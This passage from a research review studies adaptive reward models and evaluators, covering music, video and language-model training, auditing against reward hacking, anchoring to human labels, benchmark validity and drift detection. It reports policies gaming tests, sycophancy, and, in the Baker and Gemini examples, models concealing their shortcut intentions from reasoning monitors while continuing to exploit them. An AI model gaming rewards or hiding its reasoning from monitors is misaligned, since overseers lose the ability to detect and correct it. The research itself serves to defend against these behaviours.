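The researchers added a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from human-composed ones. The policy earns an extra reward of $-\log(1-D)$ for each sequence, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the sequence is human-composed.

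A discriminator that learns too quickly rejects everything the policy writes, which leaves the policy with no signal about which outputs are closer to real music. Wu and colleagues therefore update the discriminator less often than the policy. For the first 200 policy updates, they update it once every five policy updates. After that, they update it only when the extra reward has averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 63%. Over 1,000 policy updates, they updated the discriminator 40 times in the first 200 and only 27 times in the remaining 800.

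The table gives results on test melodies. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns among the chord sequences.

| Chords from | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Policy trained on fixed rewards | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Policy trained with the discriminator as well | 0.497 | 26.6 |
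| Human composers | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony, and did so again with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The diversity measure isn't fully independent, because it uses part of one of the fixed reward models. But 12 experienced musicians who played with the system said it adapted faster and gave them more control than an earlier system trained without a discriminator.

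Wu and colleagues compared an updated discriminator with no discriminator instead of a frozen one, so this experiment doesn't show that *updating* the discriminator helped. They also didn't test other update schedules.

The updated discriminator didn't prevent exploitation on its own either. The full system also had fixed penalties for faults such as long silences and invalid output. Without these penalties, the policy learned to write sequences that broke the format for chords, and restoring only the penalty for invalid output stopped this. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony to 0.456, because music can sound realistic without fitting the melody.

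### Ten reward updates per step in video

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) used a much faster schedule. Their method, CoRe, updates the reward model 5 to 10 times for each update of the policy, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. To save computation, the reward model scores the generator's compressed internal version of a video instead of the finished frames.

Training on a fixed version of this reward model without safeguards ruined the videos within 100 steps. The videos degraded more slowly when the generator also kept training on real videos. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while the share of videos with substantial movement fell from 68% to 28%.

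Updating the reward model did not prevent the shift to still videos. In two runs with an updated reward model but without CoRe's other safeguards, the share of moving videos rose to 84–90%, then fell to 17–19%. Some standard quality measures improved during the fall, because a still video is very consistent from one frame to the next.

Su and colleagues blame the generator's target score, which was 0.9 in these runs, although the reward model gave even real videos only about 0.55. Training therefore kept pushing for a higher score. CoRe instead compares each generated video with a real one for the same prompt and stops pushing once the two scores are equal, which was already the case in 44% of generator steps.

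CoRe has several other safeguards:

- The reward model also compares good real videos with bad ones, so that it learns about quality and not only about whether a video is real.
- The generator keeps training on real videos.
- Another term in the generator's loss, the kernel anchor, pulls the internal features of each generated video towards those of a preferred real video.

The fairest test of these changes started from a shared checkpoint. After 100 more steps, 57% of videos had substantial movement with the target of 0.9, compared with 69% with the relative target. The kernel anchor raised the share by another 12 to 15 percentage points. The test used only 72 videos, so chance could shift each figure by about 5 points. On VBench, a broad benchmark of video quality, the complete method raised the original generator's score from 83.96 to 84.92.

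CoRe's stability over a long run is unproven. According to the paper's appendix, CoRe's generator had trained for only 200 to 300 steps, while one of the runs without the safeguards had trained for 550 when its collapse was recorded. The fixed-reward baseline's results are also uncertain, because two tables give different figures for step 500. One reports movement in 54% of videos and an image quality of 67.1, while the other reports 67% and 60.0.

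The generator can also steer this reward model in an unusual way, because only the reward model's final layers are its own, and they read features from the generator's network. Each generator update therefore changes how the reward model represents every video, even between the reward model's own updates. Continued training on real videos slows this drift, but Su and colleagues did not measure how much the drift alone changed the scores.

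### No test of speed alone

| Experiment | Evaluator updates | Old data kept | New labels from | Quality measured by | Result of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | once per 6,000 policy steps | none, a sample or all | simulated rater | the same simulated rater | less overoptimisation, best with all data |
| Hong and colleagues | every policy step | none after initial training | answer-checking program and rewritten solutions | benchmarks with known answers | no collapse |
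| Wu and colleagues | 67 times in 1,000 policy updates | all human-composed music | whether a person or the policy wrote the chords | harmony, diversity and musicians | more variety, but no frozen discriminator for comparison |
| Su and colleagues | 5 to 10 times per generator step | all real videos | real videos ranked above generated ones | video benchmarks | collapse without safeguards, improvement with them |

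None of these experiments varied only how fast the evaluator adapted. Wolf and colleagues changed how much data the reward model kept and where the policy started, but always retrained after the same number of steps. Hong and colleagues compared updating with not updating, as did Mutual-Taught. In Cooper, the updated reward model also received the program's verdicts during policy training, while the fixed one did not. A fairer baseline would have been a fixed reward model trained in advance on the same number of program-checked pairs.

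The video experiments come closest to testing speed, because the two runs without safeguards used different learning rates for the generator. The run with the lower rate took more steps to collapse, but each step was less than half as large, so this doesn't show that a reward model with more time to keep up gives better protection.

The update schedules of CoRe and the music discriminator don't show whether faster-adapting reward models are easier to exploit. Both methods improved on their baselines, even though CoRe's reward model updates up to 300 times as often per policy update as the music discriminator did after its warm-up. But these update counts aren't comparable measures of speed, because CoRe updates a few small layers, while the music discriminator is an entire network.

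CoRe would be convenient for a proper test. Researchers could update the reward model 1, 5 or 20 times per generator step, keep everything else the same, and continue until each run collapsed or clearly stabilised. With CoRe's current labels, this would measure only how the policy steers the reward model through its choice of outputs, because a generated video always ranks below the preferred real one. Testing steering through the labels would require raters whom the policy could mislead.

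### Exploits that disappear from view

In all four experiments, something outside the policy, such as a simulated rater or human-composed music, determined what counted as good. In their April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues warn that without such grounding, an evaluator and a policy that adapt closely to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. The evaluator's scores would then look stable and high and would not reveal the problem. The survey's example is URPO, a method in which one model both answers questions and judges the answers. Judgments generated entirely by the model often failed to make it a reliable judge, and it still needed human preference data.

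Like other gold-score experiments, those by Wolf and colleagues can't detect shortcuts that also earn undeserved high scores from the simulated rater. This limitation affects the mathematics results less because the benchmark problems have known answers.

Training against a detector can also hide exploitation instead of removing it. The survey describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a coding model's written reasoning. At first, this monitor detected reward hacking better than one that saw only the model's actions. When the researchers made the monitor's output part of the reward, the model learned to omit its intentions from its written reasoning while continuing to exploit the tests.

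Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This result shows how a policy can respond to a penalty that depends on what the policy discloses. It is not evidence that fast updating causes concealment, because the penalty was not an adaptive evaluator. An updated evaluator that relied on the same written reasoning could have the same weakness, and its developers might mistake a fall in detected exploits for success.

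### Training the detector in advance

An evaluator can also adapt before the main policy begins training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) froze the reward model and trained two other models, a hacker and an auditor. The hacker is a language model that learns to get high scores without being caught. The auditor is a classifier that reads the reward model's internal representation of an answer and estimates the probability $A$ that the answer is genuinely good.

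After a warm-up, the auditor updates only when the hacker is successfully fooling it, much like the music discriminator. It also keeps a store of old exploits that it failed to catch, so that it doesn't forget them as the hacker changes tactics. Beigi and colleagues then freeze the auditor and train a new policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the original score and $\gamma$ sets how severely the auditor's doubts reduce it. With $\gamma = 1$, an answer that scores 5 but has only a 10% chance of being genuine earns 0.5.

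The formula works as intended only for positive scores. If the same suspicious answer had scored −2, it would have earned −0.2, so the auditor's adjustment would have raised its reward. Scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so developers would need to shift them before using this formula.

The researchers also tested a simpler use of the hacker. They retrained the reward model once on the hacker's answers, then trained the policy against the retrained model. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Sycophancy measures how often the model gives in to a user who disagrees with a correct answer, and code gaming measures how often it exploits visible tests instead of solving the problem.

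| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model on known exploits reduced both problems considerably but also made the policy less helpful. The auditor reduced them further and kept nearly all the helpfulness. It seems easier to train a separate classifier to recognise exploits than to correct the reward model without damaging its other judgments. Even so, code gaming remained almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

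The final policy can't change the auditor, because none of its answers enter the auditor's training data. Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing the auditor is safe because the hacker searched harder for ways to evade it than an ordinary policy would. This argument holds only if the hacker found the exploits that matter. If, during a longer run, the final policy finds one that the hacker missed, the frozen auditor will keep approving it.

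## What anchoring to fixed human judgments gains and costs

The auditor that Beigi and colleagues froze is an anchor because the policy's outputs can't change it. Developers can hold at least three things fixed: the reward model's parameters, a set of human labels in its training data, and the standard that people apply when they label new answers.

| Held fixed | What this prevents | What it leaves open |
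|---|---|---|
| The reward model's parameters | all steering | static exploitation, which new labels can't correct |
| A set of human labels | the loss of old judgments in retraining | false new labels, and behaviour that the old labels don't cover |
| The standard for new labels | a gradual shift towards whatever the policy produces | raters' mistakes about individual answers |

Keeping one of these fixed doesn't keep the others fixed. Ackermann and colleagues kept the same labels throughout, but reweighting them changed the reward model's parameters. The same raters may also apply different standards over time, because people change their minds. And a fixed standard may be a bad one, as it was in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, where simulated users rewarded harm.

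### How much weight old labels should get

Old labels dilute false new ones, but they may be out of date. Suppose a reward model is trained on $n_0$ old labels for long answers that average 5. The correct score for the current policy's long answers is $5 + S$, where $S$ is negative if, for instance, long answers used to be thorough and are now padded. The developers add $n$ new labels, of which a share $p$ is wrong by $D$, so the new labels average $5 + S + pD$.

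If the reward model averages all the labels, the old ones have a weight of $w = n_0/(n_0+n)$, and its error is

$$\text{error} = (1-w)\,pD - wS$$

The first term is the error from false labels and the second is from staleness. With 3,000 old labels and 1,000 new ones, $w$ is 0.75. If a quarter of the new labels are 4 points too high and $S$ is 0.5, false labels add 0.25 and staleness subtracts 0.375, for a total error of −0.125. The old labels alone would give an error of −0.5, and the new ones alone would give +1.

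The mixture does well here because the two errors have opposite signs. They have the same sign if the policy's long answers have become worse while raters overrate them, which seems likely when a policy is exploiting its raters. With $S$ at −0.5, the mixture's error is 0.625, which is worse than using only the old labels. When the errors have the same sign, no mixture can be more accurate than the better of the two sources.

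Developers usually won't know which case they are in. If both are equally likely, the expected squared error is $w^2S^2 + (1-w)^2(pD)^2$, which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{(pD)^2}{(pD)^2 + S^2}$$

The table gives the best weight on the old labels when false labels are wrong by 4 points.

| False new labels, $p$ | Size of $S$ | Errors have opposite signs | Errors add up | Signs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
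| 5% | 0.5 | 29% | 0% | 14% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| 5% | 2 | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| 25% | 2 | 33% | 0% | 20% |

The best weight for the fixed human judgments rises with the share of false labels and falls as the correct score moves away from the old one. The model leaves out random noise, which would favour giving more weight to the larger set of labels.

An anchor also loses weight as developers add data. After ten batches of 1,000 new labels, the 3,000 old ones have a weight of 23%, down from 75% after the first batch. In the first example, the error rises from −0.125 to 0.65, even though $p$ and $S$ stay the same. Developers have to set the anchor's weight deliberately to keep its influence constant.

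Old labels can also stop a feedback loop that slow updating would only delay. In the earlier calculation, an evaluator with bias $b$ received new labels with bias $cb$, and with $c$ at 1.5 a fast evaluator's bias tripled in five updates. If half the weight goes to old labels without this bias, the average bias of the labels is only $0.75b$, and the fast evaluator's bias falls from 1 to 0.51 over the same five updates. The bias shrinks whenever the weight on old labels, $w$, is greater than $1 - 1/c$. But the old labels must cover the behaviour that the bias favours. They can't correct a bias towards flattery, for example, if none of the old answers contained flattery.

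### Why the right standard moves

$S$ would more often be zero if people knew in advance what they wanted from every possible answer. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. The practitioners graded a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets, and grading led five of them to change their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift.

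Participants sometimes added a criterion when they noticed a new type of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted one they already had. Two first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because they depended on which outputs people happened to see. They conclude that people may need to grade again whenever the outputs change.

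The study was small, used a task the researchers chose, and didn't show that the later criteria were better. Adding a criterion after seeing a new kind of error fills a gap. Relaxing a criterion because the model keeps failing it may be sensible, but it could also let a policy lower the standard without anyone intending it. The two kinds of change can look the same in the labels.

People's preferences can change outside the grading task too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. Suppose an AI system earns whatever score Bob would give at the time. It loses 100 points for showing him the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 for each later one, so influencing him produces a net gain from the third step.

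Scoring the system by Bob's initial preferences removes this incentive if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him and try to draw him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodic retraining may not end the lock-in, because Bob would keep telling the system that he likes what he sees.

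Initial preferences can even justify changing someone in a way they will regret. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. One objective resembles the counterfactual remedy because it uses the preferences people would have had without the system. This lets preferences develop naturally, but it prevents the system from helping people improve on that development, and the system may still push Derek into poetry. The examples are constructed and involve individual users rather than paid raters comparing answers. Still, a reward model anchored to old labels resembles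 the system that follows initial preferences, and it has the same weakness if those preferences were mistaken.

Old labels may also fail to cover a new behaviour. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies against frozen reward models for clinical counselling and short stories. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Human comparisons of individual stories could hardly have prevented this, because nothing is wrong with a single story about a galactic empire, and the repetition is visible only across many stories.

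### Who should change the standard

The standard can change without following the policy's outputs. People the policy has had little chance to influence could decide when to revise the standard. In the simple model, they would estimate $S$ directly, so developers wouldn't have to infer it from labels that may be false.

Developers could give an independent group a mix of old and new answers without saying which are which, along with more time and better tools than ordinary raters have. If the group also disagrees with the old labels on old answers, the standard has probably changed. If it agrees with the old labels but disagrees with the ordinary raters about new answers, the policy has probably misled those raters.

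*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which a human reviewer labels each sampled conversation independently of the AI judge. If the two disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning before making the final decision. The results update reference sets that developers use to test human raters and new versions of the judge. A persuasive explanation from the judge could sway the second reviewer, so the final labels may not be fully independent of the judge.

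Complete independence isn't possible, because criteria drift means people must see new answers to find out what they think of them. Developers can at least avoid training the policy on the independent group's verdicts, so that training doesn't select answers for their effect on that group. This protection is also limited, since the policies that Wen and colleagues trained misled people whose verdicts weren't used in training. Extra time and tools for checking answers may therefore matter more than keeping the group separate.

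### Whether fixed benchmarks predict the results of training

Developers often use a fixed set of judgments to test reward models rather than train them. They choose the reward model that most often picks the better answer on a benchmark and hope it will also train the best policy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick the one acceptable answer among four. Many of the labels come from correctness checks, not raters' preferences. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection, where the reward model picks one of 16 answers from an unchanging policy.

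Benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Very low scores did indicate poor results, but suitable reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped significantly if the reward model was built from a different model than the policy or was trained on different kinds of prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good training results.

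Distribution shift may explain part of this difference, since best-of-16 selection uses only answers that the starting policy already writes. But a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of the policy's improvement even when measured on the training prompts. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model's score as true quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's true improvement was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. Trends were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

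Their explanation is that accuracy counts all errors equally, although errors affect training differently. If a reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one but scores both below the policy's average, training generally makes both less likely, so the wrong order does little harm. Some errors help. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre answer earned 0.8 and all others earned −1. The policy was initially more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, and it got stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored that answer at −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

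Shang and colleagues tried an accuracy measure that ignores mistakes when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. The measure also depends on the policy, so a score from a fixed benchmark doesn't stay valid as the policy changes.

A reward model can also choose correctly for the wrong reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two AI judges that explain their choices, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Their accuracies on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The reward rose steadily in training with both judges, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

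On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a reason that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might correctly prefer a comforting reply, but only because it uses bullet points. The benchmark counts that choice as right, but the same preference rewards a policy for adding bullet points to everything. A comparison of two judges can't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse. The percentages also depend on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which decided whether each reason matched.

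The original RewardBench has similar problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores correlated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) suggests that scores above 90 no longer distinguish reward models well, and that vulnerability to reward hacking matters more. In its experiments, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise reward scores by making answers longer, while answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

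Benchmarks made for a particular purpose can predict training results better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. A general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its benchmark predicts results after PPO better than other benchmarks do. Each benchmark's developers ran the comparison themselves. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's pessimistic scores predict training results better than its average does. This makes sense if policy training tends to find a reward model's largest errors.

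### Combining fast updates with a fixed part

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains its evaluator on the current policy's answers and on a fixed set of ranked answers. One language model, the generator, reads several of the policy's answers to a prompt and writes a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A second, frozen model applies the criteria to each answer. The generator is rewarded for criteria that some answers meet and others don't, which keeps the scores from converging as the policy improves.

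As the paper points out, this reward would stay the same if every yes became a no, even though that would reverse the ranking. Because the reward doesn't depend on the direction of the ranking, and neither does MetaRM's difference loss, the generator also earns a reward when its criteria put the fixed answers in the right order. It doesn't see those answers when it writes the criteria, which makes it harder to exploit their peculiarities.

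| Generator trained on | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fixed rankings only | 52.7% |
| Separating the current policy's answers only | 56.9% |
| Both | 58.1% |

The anchor added only 1.2 points, perhaps because the language model behind the generator could already distinguish better answers from worse ones fairly well. But this comparison measured the generator's accuracy on fixed benchmarks, which may not predict the results of training. In a separate test, the researchers updated the generator on an improved policy's answers, then used it to train that policy further. The policy improved on all four performance measures, and by more than it did with the old generator. Updating therefore helped, but one extra round is too short to show whether the anchor would prevent steering. The anchor's rankings don't have to come from people.

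Baldo and colleagues use the opposite arrangement in their method, Dynalize. The human-preference reward model stays frozen, and a list of penalties adapts. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time, and penalties that the policy no longer triggers drop off the list. The policy's reward is

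$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{fixed}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

| Measure | Frozen reward model alone | With adaptive penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling benchmark, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling benchmark, late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Story benchmark, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Story benchmark, late in training | 56.0 | 60.8 |

The penalties greatly reduced the late decline and also improved the best checkpoints. The frozen reward model's score was lower with penalties in both tasks, so a developer who watched only that score would have chosen the worse policy. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the bad patterns they had found, but retraining didn't prevent reward hacking, and the penalties still improved the results.

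The design also limits how much a policy can gain by influencing the adaptive part, which only subtracts from the frozen reward model's score. The policy could avoid a penalty but could never earn more than the frozen score. It could still gain an advantage if the adaptive part mistakenly penalized better answers. The human judgments remain fixed, but the penalties that correct them come from language models and so depend on an AI system's judgment of what is undesirable.

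### Checking an evaluator against labels it never trains on

Developers can check whether updates are making an evaluator worse by comparing its scores with a set of human labels used only for testing. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) develops such a check for companies that use an AI judge to monitor a product. When scores fall, the company can't tell whether the product got worse or the judge changed. In Li's method, the current judge regularly scores a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. The answers and labels stay the same, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge must have changed.

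Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised most average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 held-out answers and one rescored for every five new product answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 held-out answers and one rescored for every 20 new product answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When the judge had not changed, the 200-answer version raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every score, a common practice, raised false alarms in 75% of runs on the first dataset.

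Detection took a median of about 500 product answers, partly because calling a large AI judge is expensive. An ordinary reward model is much cheaper, so developers could score all 200 held-out answers after every update.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes measuring drift as 1 minus the correlation between an evaluator's current and original scores on a frozen set of answers. This measure stays at zero if every score rises by the same amount, which suits reward models trained on comparisons. The survey describes the measure as untested.

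Both methods detect change, but an adaptive reward model is supposed to change. A large shift in its scores on old answers might mean that the policy has steered it or that it has learned a better standard. Stable scores are no more reassuring, because a frozen reward model never changes its scores on the held-out set, however badly a policy exploits it.

Developers therefore also need fresh human labels for the current policy's answers. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label a sample of about 300 explanations a week, with extra weight on newer items in the catalogue. The system compares the judge's performance with that of at least three human raters, so the judge isn't penalized for cases where people also disagree. Throughout a large online trial, the judge stayed within the human range and needed no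 retuning. Each week's sample is then added to the data used to develop the judge, so that sample provides an independent check only once.

A sample of 300 human comparisons can miss a gradual decline in how often a reward model agrees with people. If the model agrees on 70% of them, chance alone typically shifts that figure by 2.6 percentage points. A loss of one point a week could therefore go unnoticed for several weeks, and a fast-updating reward model might go through thousands of updates in that time.

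Li's method and the weekly samples both monitor judges in use that no policy is being trained against. To test held-out checks during such training, researchers could train two copies of the same policy, each against its own fast-updating reward model. In one run only, they would reject any reward model update that lowered accuracy on held-out human labels. They would need a second held-out set to measure the result, because repeatedly using the first to choose updates would gradually fit the reward model to it.
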